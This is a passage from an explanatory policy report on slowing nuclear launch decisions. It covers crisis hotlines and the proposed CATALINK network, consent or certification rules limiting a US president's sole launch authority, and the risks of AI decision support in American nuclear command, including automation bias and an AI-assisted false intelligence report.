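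None of these messages stopped a leader who was about to launch a nuclear weapon. Hotlines are meant for emergencies such as a missile flying by mistake towards a nuclear-armed neighbour. The closest example is the 2022 accident, when India apparently did not use the line.

### Silence, lies and broken links

An explanation is worth little if an attacker would send the same one. Let *h* be the chance that a government whose missile flew by accident explains this in time, and *d* the chance that an attacker sends the same explanation as a lie. The odds that the missile is a real attack then change as follows:

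*odds after an explanation = odds before × d / h*

*odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − h)*

The table starts from a 10% chance of a real attack and sets *h* at 90%. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Attacker would lie 50% of the time | Attacker would lie 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack after an explanation arrives | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Chance of attack if nothing arrives | 36% | 51% |

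The explanation reduces the fear of attack by less than half if lying is easy, but by far more if the recipient can check it. An attacker gains little from a lie that the other side will soon expose, which is why Johnson's remark about the carriers worked. A government explaining an accidental launch could likewise give the missile's course and expected point of impact, which the other side could check against its radar track.

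Silence on a normally reliable hotline is alarming. A leader who calls and gets no answer may conclude that the other side is hiding something, even if the duty officer is only waiting for permission to speak. North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering South Korea's calls when relations worsened, once for nearly two years from February 2016. South Korean officials could treat that silence as a habit, but silence from a government that usually answers would be harder to interpret.

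War makes this worse by damaging the links. If the recipient knows the link has a 50% chance of being down, silence raises the chance of attack in the right-hand column to only 16%, but half of the honest explanations never arrive. Cutting undersea cables, destroying satellites or hacking networks could cause this, possibly by accident.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, ran an exercise on the problem at the Geneva workshop. Participants played four fictional nuclear-armed countries whose communications failed one after another, beginning with undersea cables. They found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate deception from technical faults. Some tried social media and public speeches, which raised new doubts about who was speaking. Intermediaries were more credible but slow. The exercise is more useful for illustrating the danger than for measuring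 it, because the findings are preliminary and the institute is promoting a new hotline.

Forgery is another risk. A Russian prankster once got through to the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, by posing as the UN secretary-general, and AI can now imitate voices and faces far more convincingly. A well-encrypted text line is safer than a telephone call. Even under the 1963 agreement, each government prepared the tapes of code keys for its own messages and delivered them through the other government's embassy in its own capital, so a forger would have needed a copy of the tape. The Geneva participants recommended cryptographic proof of identity at every stage. But such proof identifies only the device that sent a message, so officers would also need a way to confirm that the leader had approved it.

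### CATALINK

CATALINK is a proposed hotline for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, meant to keep working when other links have failed. The idea came from a workshop described in the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), and the Institute for Security and Technology now leads the project. Existing hotlines connect countries in pairs, so linking all nine nuclear-armed states this way would take 36 lines. With a shared network, each state would need only one connection.

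The design has three parts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026). The leader or an official types a text message on a simple device called the Puck. The Broker, an interface between the device and the outside world, chooses a route for the message. The message then travels over any available network, including a dedicated one called ROCCS. ROCCS is a permanently active mesh of relays that uses several radio frequencies and other channels. If some relays fail, the others can pass the message on.

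The designers also want rival governments to be able to trust the equipment. They keep the code short and public, and plan to prove mathematically that the hardware and software work as intended. Each government would build its own devices from suppliers it trusts, so none would have to install a rival's machine near its leader.

CATALINK has made more technical than political progress. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, has described it as ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. Prototype code is public, and the Swiss and German foreign ministries give the project financial and diplomatic support. But the institute still called it a blueprint in December 2025, and the May 2026 brief treats interest from nuclear-armed states as yet to come. CATALINK would need most of these states to join, and ideally all.

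If governments adopted CATALINK, it would probably help most after the first nuclear explosions in a limited war, when ordinary links might be down and leaders might have hours to agree to stop fighting. It would help less in the first minutes of a missile warning, because its messages are meant to take minutes to arrive, and people would still have to write, read and believe them. It would make forged messages and broken links less likely, but it would not make a reluctant government answer, which has been the main problem between Washington and Beijing.

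### The cost in deterrence

A hotline does little to weaken deterrence because it leaves every weapon and order unchanged. It may even support deterrence, since a leader can use it to state a threat precisely. Kosygin did this on 10 June 1967, and his threat raised the danger of a clash between the superpowers. Simon and Simon credit the level-headed American response for the outcome more than the hotline itself. They also mention the drawback that two larger powers may settle a matter between themselves before consulting their allies.

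The more serious risk is that an attacker could use the line to stall. Suppose Moscow launched a real attack and told the president that the launch was an accident and that proof would follow in ten minutes. Waiting for the proof would mean missing the deadline for launching the 400 silo missiles, which would be a real loss if the president relied on launching them early. A president who planned to ride out the attack anyway would lose nothing by waiting, and would know within half an hour whether the message was true.

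## Requiring a leader to consult before ordering nuclear use

A government can also slow its own nuclear decisions by requiring the leader to consult other officials or get their consent. Consultation can bring out facts and objections that the leader has missed. Requiring consent also lets those officials stop the order. An American president has sole authority to order nuclear use, so neither is required, though officials expect the president to consult the National Security Council.

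Sole authority began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. President Harry Truman said the atomic bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and he kept the decision in the White House. A senator quoted him at a 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). The rule still keeps any general from starting a nuclear war, but it does not protect against a president's mistakes. Knight-Boyle cites a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

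### What officers verify

The emergency conference that follows a missile warning is meant to establish what is happening. If the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer running the Pentagon's command centre convenes a separate nuclear decision conference. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command would normally take part. But advisers can miss the call, and Blair, writing for the Arms Control Association, reports that at times only the head of Strategic Command joined the president.

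The command centre verifies that the order comes from the president, who reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". Officers then send a message of about 150 characters with the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare part of the message with codes in their own safes. None of these steps tests whether the order is wise. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary does not confirm the order, and the president's military advisers must transmit it and carry it out.

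Officers must refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told senators in 2017 that he would have refused to carry out a disproportionate first strike. His successors might not get the chance to refuse, because a launch order, as described in *Loose Cannons* (Blair 2020), goes straight from the command centre to the submarines, bombers and silo crews. Strategic Command would receive it at the same moment, probably too late to stop it.

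The crews cannot tell why the president gave the order. Five crews control each squadron of 50 silo missiles, and any two can launch all 50, so the missiles would still launch if the other three refused. Submarines have a little more protection. Blair expects that they would surface to confirm an order that arrived with no earlier rise in alert.

Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war than about one who orders a nuclear strike without any preceding crisis. The officers receiving an unprompted order would find it strange, but during a war almost any order has a plausible reason.

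### Improvised checks in 1974 and 2021

In the summer of 1974, as Watergate was forcing President Richard Nixon from office, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. Blair describes a larger group that also included the White House chief of staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

There is better evidence for a vaguer instruction. According to TIME, the New York Times reported about two weeks after Nixon resigned that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had acted to stop unauthorised orders from reaching military units. The writer Blaine Taylor quotes Schlesinger as saying he told General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that every White House order had to come to Schlesinger immediately. Brown recalled that he would have heard of any such order in two minutes and been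 in Schlesinger's office 30 seconds later. He was talking about orders to troops. A nuclear order would already have reached the launch crews by then, based on the fastest times Knight-Boyle gives for today's system.

Historians disagree about how much of this happened. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* calls the story a myth. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* replies that most historians believe it, and that nobody would have written such an order down. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office credits Schlesinger with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders. Schlesinger probably told Brown something of the kind, but the claim that he mentioned nuclear weapons rests on later, second-hand accounts.

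The second episode is better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after a mob attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask about President Donald Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. In September, Milley told Congress that after speaking to Pelosi he had held a short meeting to refresh his staff on the procedures, and that he had told the acting defence secretary about the call. He denied trying to change the process or put himself in the chain of command (Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*).

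The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa give a more dramatic version, summarised by The Japan Times (2021). In their account, Milley told senior officers to consult him before carrying out any order to attack, and had each of them agree aloud, which he considered an oath.

The two versions are closer than they seem, because presidential directives already placed the chairman on the call as an adviser. Milley may have been reminding officers of a procedure that included him. Whether he made his involvement a condition remains in dispute. According to a transcript in Mediaite's *Extraordinary Moment Jan. 6 Committee Reveals Gen. Milley Agreed With Pelosi*, he guaranteed Pelosi "110 percent" that the military would do nothing illegal or crazy. He could not deliver on that guarantee, because a president could have given the order without him.

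No president ordered a launch in 1974 or 2021, so Schlesinger's and Milley's instructions were not tested. Officers would have had no legal duty to put them ahead of the president's orders. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) argue that disobedience without clear legal backing is an unreliable safeguard and damages civilian control of the armed forces. They prefer a formal rule.

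### Certification, Congress or a small council

Under Betts and Waxman's rule, the defence secretary would certify that a first-use order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name someone to act for them. The rule would make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to pass off a forged order as the president's. It would not apply when the country was under attack. Representative Scott Peters introduced a similar bill in May 2025, under which the defence secretary alone would certify the order to Congress.

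Blair considers this one of the stronger proposals but fears that the attorney general would approve orders automatically. Military lawyers have already approved war plans that, by his count, include many hundreds of targets inside cities. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* suggests that several departments fully review the legality of every planned option in advance. During a crisis, the attorney general would then only have to judge whether the circumstances matched the ones the lawyers had in mind.

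Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would bar spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Senator William Fulbright tried to pass a similar bill in 1972, according to Whitlark (2019), who urges caution before legislating. Markey's bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee in January 2025, and a bill-tracking page, wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, shows no later action. Markey also drafted it as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

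The third proposal is a small council, described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2020). Two officials from the presidential line of succession would have to approve any nuclear order, including one to retaliate. Each would vote yes or no on the president's chosen plan, and could veto it as illegal or unwise, or because the president seemed unfit.

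The first three people in the presidential line of succession are the vice president, the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. Any two of them would include at least one member of Congress, and the president cannot fire any of them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks where they are, in case one of them has to take over. In January 2021, William Perry, a former defence secretary, made a related proposal, urging Joe Biden to share the authority to order nuclear use with a select group in Congress (AFP's *Biden urged to renounce sole control of US nuclear weapons* (2021)).

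The times in the last column are rough estimates.

| Proposal | Who must agree | If someone cannot be reached | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification, for first use only | Defence secretary and attorney general | A designated substitute acts | Minutes if lawyers have already reviewed the plan, otherwise hours |
| Vote of Congress, for first use only | Majorities in both chambers | Congress needs a quorum | A day at best, possibly weeks |
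| Small council, for all use | Two officials in the line of succession | The president acts with one official, or alone | One minute if both are on the call, several if not |

The estimate for Congress assumes that it could act as fast as it did in 1941, when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A vote on a secret strike plan would probably take longer. Blair also points out that if the crisis took an unexpected turn after authorisation, the president would still hold the permission and could use it badly.

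### First use and retaliation

A president considering first use usually has hours or days, so a rule that takes a few hours does little harm and guarantees that somebody else examines the order. The delay could be dangerous, however, when an enemy seems about to launch. Blair thinks a vote of Congress might take too long if North Korea were preparing an imminent strike. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the 2017 hearing that the president has constitutional authority to pre-empt an imminent attack but would need Congress to start a war with North Korea. The hard cases would therefore be those where people disagree about how imminent the attack is, and the intelligence is often ambiguous.

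In Blair's timeline, the president has seven minutes to decide once missiles are in the air. If two council members have already heard the briefing and take one minute to vote, the president keeps six of those minutes. If staff start looking for them only after the president has chosen, and need four minutes to find them, one to brief them and one for the vote, that leaves the president one minute to think. For a missile from a submarine near the coast, even the one-minute vote could be too long.

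The Union of Concerned Scientists would let the president go ahead alone if officials could not reach the others "quickly". The rule would need a specific time limit. A three-minute wait would use up nearly half of the seven minutes, while a 30-second wait would often mean no consultation at all.

Giving up launch on warning removes most of this difficulty, because a president who rides out the attack can consult the council afterwards. The Union recommends both giving up launch on warning and requiring consultation. Winnefeld's delayed order would also give the council more time to vote, and it could spend the hours after the order deciding whether to cancel the strike.

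The Markey bill may restrict launch on warning, though it does not mention it. It treats a US nuclear attack as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally. Because missiles in flight have not yet struck anything, the bill, read literally, would bar a president from launching before they landed unless Congress had already authorised the attack or the two officials were willing to call the enemy launch a strike.

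A law journal survey, *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes a much broader definition of second use, which includes responses to chemical, biological, or overwhelming conventional attacks. The same presidential order could need consent under one definition but not the other, so it would be better to settle the definition before a crisis.

### Russia, Pakistan and India

Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have nuclear briefcases like the one Yeltsin opened in 1995, but outside specialists disagree about whether either man must add a code before an order takes effect. If one of them must, Russia has a two-person rule that the United States lacks, though it would be a weak one because the president appoints both men and can dismiss them.

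Pakistan's prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and military chiefs. Pakistani officials have said it decides by consensus, or by majority if that fails. But the armed forces control the weapons, and many outside analysts doubt that the civilians could overrule them. During the fighting with India in May 2025, the military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority, and the defence minister then said that no meeting was scheduled. The announcement may have been meant more as a signal to Washington and Delhi than as a summons to the members.

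In January 2003, India's cabinet described an arrangement in which only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice and carries out orders. It is unclear from the public statement whether the prime minister needs the other members' agreement. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so the Political Council would mostly be deciding how to retaliate, and a force built to survive an attack gives it time to meet.

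On paper, India and Pakistan give the decision to groups, while Russia and the United States give it to one person. These formal rules are poor evidence of how many people could stop a launch, because a council whose members never refuse the chairman does not check him, even if it has to meet first.

### What a consent rule would cost

American doctrine has always kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to defend allies. An ally facing invasion would wonder whether a vote in Congress would come in time, or pass at all. Kehler warned senators that changes to the launch process could weaken allies' confidence and confuse the crews. A vote in favour might make the threat more believable, because an adversary could no longer hope that the president was bluffing, but allies cannot count on Congress voting that way. Certification would worry them less because the president picks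 both of the officials involved, though this also makes it a weaker check on the president.

A badly designed consultation rule could let an enemy block lawful retaliation by killing or cutting off a single official. Suppose three people must all agree, nobody can replace them, and an attack has an independent 20% chance of killing or cutting off each one. There is then a 49% chance that the United States cannot lawfully retaliate. The council proposal avoids this problem by letting the president act alone, and the certification proposal avoids it by not applying when the country is under attack. Knight-Boyle's objection that a missing official could leave the country unable to respond is therefore strong against a plain two-person rule but weak against these two proposals.

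From 1957 to 1968, American standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whether or not both had taken part. President Lyndon Johnson revised the orders after his advisers all recommended it.

The constitutional objection is that the president commands the armed forces, so neither Congress nor a cabinet officer can veto a military order. Reformers answer that only Congress can declare war. Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, concluded in 1984 that "presidential first use is unlawful". The federation's *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* mentions his view and describes the extent of Congress's power as unresolved. A president could avoid the dispute by voluntarily adopting a consultation rule, but the next president, or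 the same one acting in anger, could revoke it.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who also testified in 2017, described the more practical risk that when leaders tighten control too far, their subordinates invent workarounds to keep doing their jobs, and the leaders may not know about them. For example, officers who doubted that the attorney general would answer the telephone at night might quietly arrange for a standing certificate.

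Knight-Boyle finds serious drawbacks in every proposal and suggests that sole authority may be the best system available while nuclear weapons exist. That is hard to dispute for retaliation within minutes, but much less convincing for first use in a regional war, where there is time to consult and doing so would probably delay the decision by only a few hours. Certification backed by advance legal review looks like the least burdensome improvement for first use, though a determined president could probably find an official willing to sign.

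### Several people and one AI assessment

Consulting more people helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes, and AI may make that harder to ensure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable held that February, lists advice to the president and support for conferences with military leaders among the possible uses of AI. If the president, the defence secretary and the attorney general all read the same AI assessment, an error in it could mislead all three.

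Suppose an adversary is not in fact about to attack. Let *a* be the chance that the AI system wrongly reports that it is. Let *f* be the chance that a person approves a strike after a wrong report, and *g* the chance after a correct one. If *n* people must all agree, and they share nothing else that would make them err together, the chance of a mistaken strike is

*a fⁿ + (1 − a) gⁿ*

The table uses 5% for *a*, 90% for *f* and 2% for *g*. All three numbers are illustrative.

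| Who must agree | Chance of a mistaken strike |
|---|---|
| The president alone, using the AI assessment | 6.4% |
| The president and two officials, all using it | 3.6% |
| The same three, but one official works without it | 0.26% |
| Three people whose errors are all independent | 0.03% |

The two extra officials reduce the risk by less than half when everyone relies on the same AI assessment. Withholding the assessment from one of the two reduces the risk by a further factor of about 14, even though the calculation assumes that this official is no better a judge than the others and would also be wrong 6.4% of the time. If everyone shared the assessment, it would take about 28 people to get the same protection.

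In practice, independence would mean giving one official a separate staff who work from the original intelligence and sensor readings and record their judgment before seeing the AI output or hearing what the president wants. A second AI system would not be enough if it used the same reports, since both systems would repeat any errors in those reports. The official would also need some protection from dismissal, which the council's members have but the defence secretary lacks.

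A separate team could do this respectably in a first-use decision lasting hours. In seven minutes, an official might have time to ask whether the satellites and the radars had each detected the missiles, the question that exposed the November 1979 attack warning as false. Chambers and colleagues recommend better training and conference procedures for advisers. They also list groupthink among the causes of a bad nuclear decision, and a longer meeting does not by itself prevent groupthink.

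Requiring several people to agree independently also makes it more likely that a justified strike will be blocked. If each of three people would recognise a justified strike 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will approve it only 73% of the time. After a mistaken refusal of first use, there is usually time to reconsider the next day, but an adversary might count on a refusal to retaliate.

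## AI decision support in American nuclear command

American nuclear command already uses AI to process warning data and intelligence. No public evidence shows that an AI system advises the president on whether to use nuclear weapons, but the armed forces want AI to speed up the work that leads to that decision. Supporters expect faster analysis to give a president more time to think, while critics expect the military to use the saved time to act sooner.

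### What the software does now

Missile warning uses older AI, which follows rules written by programmers, to combine data from several command centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports this and other findings from a workshop held that February. The government was probably also exploring machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data on its own, but the 30 participants could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT.

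In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that advanced AI provides "decision advantage" and improves deterrence. His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast amounts of data. "Integral" could describe uses ranging from ordering spare parts to judging whether an attack is real. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes both officials.

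The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks.

| Task | What is public | What is secret or unknown |
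|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking missiles | Software does much of the work, and people interpret the results | Whether machine learning is in service, and how often it errs |
| Judging whether an attack is real | The Pentagon wants to merge more kinds of data | Whether officers will still see each sensor's report separately |
| Sorting satellite images, including those used for targeting | Machine learning does much of the first pass | How well staff check what it discards |
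| Advising the president | Specialists have discussed possible tools | Whether any exist or are in development |

Generative AI could also influence a nuclear decision from outside the command system. The AI company Anthropic said in February 2026 that the military had used its Claude models to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. A president's advisers might read an assessment that originated with such a model, even if no nuclear system contained one.

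The president's decision aid is still a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. In a paper the Federation of American Scientists published with the findings of its February 2026 roundtable, Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official, considers how the book might change. Its pages could move to a tablet, then gain links to databases. Later versions might offer information the president seemed to want but had not asked for, and eventually recommend a course of action. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before. Much of the American command network is too old to run modern AI, which gives the government some time to decide how far to go.

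### How to spend five minutes

On Blair's timeline, eight minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the start of the president's briefing. The table shows what could happen to the five minutes saved if AI cut this to three.

| Use of the saved time | Assessment | Checking the AI output | Briefing | Deliberation | President must choose by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing saved | 8 min | – | 1 min | 7 min | Minute 17 |
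| Deliberation | 3 min | – | 1 min | 12 min | Minute 17 |
| Checking | 3 min | 5 min | 1 min | 7 min | Minute 17 |
| An earlier launch | 3 min | – | 1 min | 7 min | Minute 12 |

An earlier launch still leaves the president seven minutes to decide, but the most useful evidence may not arrive in time. Ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, so a president who has to choose by minute 12 may not know whether the radars confirm the satellite warning. AI cannot make that confirmation come sooner, because the missiles first have to come within the radars' view.

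Five minutes is also a generous estimate of the time saved. Warning crews need only about three of the eight minutes to report how confident they are. The rest is spent reaching the president and getting advisers onto the call, which practice would speed up at least as much as software would. If AI made the analysis instantaneous and changed nothing else, the president would gain three minutes. Winnefeld's delayed order would add seven minutes without any AI. Participants in the 2025 workshop said more generally that there are several ways to create decision time, and that the government had no agreed method for comparing AI with the others.

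Military planners have some reason to prefer the earlier launch, because warheads might arrive sooner than expected or an attack might cut communications with the silos. The workshop participants also worried that quick analysis would encourage leaders to decide quickly, even if nobody had formally moved the deadline.

The 2026 war with Iran gives some idea of how armed forces use the time AI saves. AI greatly reduced the time the American military needed for targeting, according to Agahi. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that the attackers struck 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. One was an elementary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. The likely cause was outdated data. Staff may have reviewed many targets well before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long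 anyone spent on each. Still, the attackers seem to have used some of the saved time to hit more targets when they could have used it to check the data. This is suggestive evidence at best for nuclear command, because speed is more of an advantage in a bombing campaign than in a decision about nuclear retaliation.

The adversary's speed matters too, though less in a missile attack, because software does not shorten a missile's flight. In a regional war, the deadline depends on when the adversary might strike again, and AI could let it strike sooner. Suppose the next strike could come in 12 hours and American staff need six hours to prepare options. These numbers and those below are illustrative.

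| Who uses AI to plan faster | Next strike possible after | Staff need | Left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| The United States only | 12 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Both sides | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| The adversary only | 4 hours | 6 hours | None |

When both sides adopt AI, the president has less time than if neither had. But if only the adversary adopts it, the president has no time at all, so critics who want the United States to hold back alone have a weak case here. A joint limit would avoid the problem if each side could trust the other to keep it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) includes the difficulty of verifying international agreements among five principles for using AI in this field.

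At the 2026 roundtable, one panellist argued that slowness is itself useful, because diplomatic messages and other human channels restrain a crisis while they run their course. The Federation of American Scientists offers no data for this, but some cases fit. Kennedy's advisers changed their minds over several days in 1962, and Pakistani officers seem to have held their fire in 2022 while they assessed the stray Indian missile. By contrast, the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 aims to speed up AI adoption and treats it as a race.

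### Advice that nobody has time to check

Participants in the 2025 workshop worried more about AI output meant for a rapid decision, such as advice to a president during a missile attack, than about output that people can check without a deadline, such as a prediction of when a part will fail. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, the charity that funded the workshop, wrote in a paper for it that leaders would probably lack the time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently. He added that people under pressure rely more heavily on technology. This tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment is called automation bias.

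Five minutes of checking is more useful when errors are easy to find. Under the model used earlier for false alarms, staff who need 5 minutes on average to find an error would catch 63% of the AI system's errors in that time. If they need 30 minutes, perhaps because nobody can explain how the software reached its answer, they would catch 15%. The AI system could therefore make 2.7 times as many mistakes as the present process before the president received more wrong assessments than now if errors take 5 minutes to find, but only 1.2 times as many if they take 30. The government would need to know how quickly people can find the system's errors, as well as how often it makes them.

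Long is more optimistic and considers the added risk of an AI false alarm modest, since software already does much of the assessment. He suggests AI could also take account of an adversary's nuclear readiness and patrol patterns. That would help officers dismiss an alarm on a quiet day, but it could mislead a president in a crisis. Suppose the odds of an attack are normally 1 to 1,000, a crisis multiplies them by 20, and a sensor report multiplies them by another 10. The odds are now 1 to 5, a 17% chance of attack. If the software has already allowed for the crisis and the president allows for it again, the president will estimate the odds at 4 to 1, an 80% chance. Showing the sensor evidence separately from the background risk would prevent this mistake.

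The wording and colour of a display also matter. In another workshop paper, Jon Wolfsthal compares a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, which a president with seven minutes to decide is unlikely to ask to see.

Even without a nuclear deadline, a false intelligence report can spread widely before anyone checks it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI in preparing the report, and it was entirely false. According to Keating's account of Lillis and Cohen's reporting, aircraft were already in the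 air when someone discovered the error, and one source believed that the incident had "almost started a war".

It is unclear how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered, so the software may have been only part of the cause. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always passed on claims without questioning the source, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. People were in charge throughout, and they presumably had much more time than a president would have in a missile attack.

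### Accurate information and the list of options

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that checking an AI system's facts would not be enough, because people can make terrible choices with accurate information. They add that AI could make this worse by delivering more of it than leaders can absorb.

Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a major city would end sooner, with no further deaths among American troops. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6% of those told it was expected to kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute this small drop to psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the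 number of victims.

Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, so the comparison made participants give more weight to its death toll. But support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

The participants were members of the public, and no AI system advised them, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to options rather than about AI. It does suggest a danger in AI planning tools, because a list with several catastrophic strikes could make the least catastrophic one easier to accept. Long expects AI to help staff produce new strike options during a crisis, and the Pentagon's current review already aims to give the president more options. Extra time would reduce the danger only if somebody used it to compare each strike with not using nuclear weapons at all.

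Additional reports could also use up the time that AI saves. A president who spends 30 seconds on each report can read 14 in seven minutes and 24 in twelve. If faster analysis gave the president twelve minutes instead of seven but doubled the number of reports to 28, four would go unread.

### The Pentagon's question to Anthropic

People also cite short deadlines as a reason not to consult anyone. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic, which did not allow the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them.

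Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports a defence official's slightly different version, in which the weapon is an intercontinental missile and the meeting took place in January. The official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

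Anthropic called this "patently false". A spokesman said every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have let the military use its models for missile defence. Neither side has published a record of the conversation, and each had a reason to describe it in its own favour.

Michael later described a case with an even shorter deadline on a podcast, The Republic reported. In his scenario, the United States would have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might not be able to "discriminate" unaided. Calling a supplier for permission would be a bad procedure with so little time, but the two sides could settle permission in advance, as Anthropic says it offered to do. Lawyers likewise review nuclear strike plans in advance.

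The hypothetical also concerned shooting missiles down. Firing an interceptor at a false target usually only wastes the interceptor, but launching a nuclear missile on a false alarm could start a war. Even a good argument for acting within 90 seconds in missile defence is therefore weak support for skipping consultation before nuclear retaliation. A president willing to ride out an attack also has much longer than 90 seconds to decide.

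### Commitments to human control

The United States has made several commitments to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but they cover different parts of the process. In its 2022 nuclear review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* traces this wording to officials who wanted the review to address AI. The word "informing" seems to extend the commitment beyond launch orders to advice. The American–Chinese statement of November 2024 is narrower, since it concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

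Congress included a statement of policy in its defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions. Most of the policy applies after the president has decided, so a system that gave bad advice but left the launch procedure untouched could comply with it.

In February 2026 the Pentagon told The Washington Post that its policy was still to have a human in the loop on all decisions about nuclear use. France and Britain have made similar promises. Russia has not, although its officials have indicated that they hold similar views.

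In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks whether a human is really in the loop if the president's only information comes from screens driven by GPT. Under the narrower wording, a human is in the loop because the president still decides. None of these commitments gives the president a minimum time to question what the screens show or requires another source of information.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Protects time to check AI advice? |
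|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop sentence in the 2022 review | Published policy; a new review is under way | Covers advice but sets no minimum time |
| American–Chinese statement | Made in 2024 as a political commitment | No |
| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | Law, in the form of a policy statement | No |
| Commitment by all nuclear-armed states | Proposal | Only if the text covers advice |
| Fail-safe reviews designed for AI | Proposal | Indirectly, by exposing rushed procedures |
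| Regular reports and independent audits | Proposal | Indirectly |
| Reserved review time or a second assessment | Proposal | Yes |

Messmer suggests extending the American–Chinese understanding to every nuclear-armed state, or having leaders make separate declarations if they cannot agree on a joint one. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) would prefer a binding agreement, with regular reports on AI in nuclear operations and independent audits. He also proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and a move away from prompt retaliation. Moving away from prompt retaliation would lengthen decision time the most, since it removes the reason for the shortest deadline.

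### Fail-safe reviews and a second assessment

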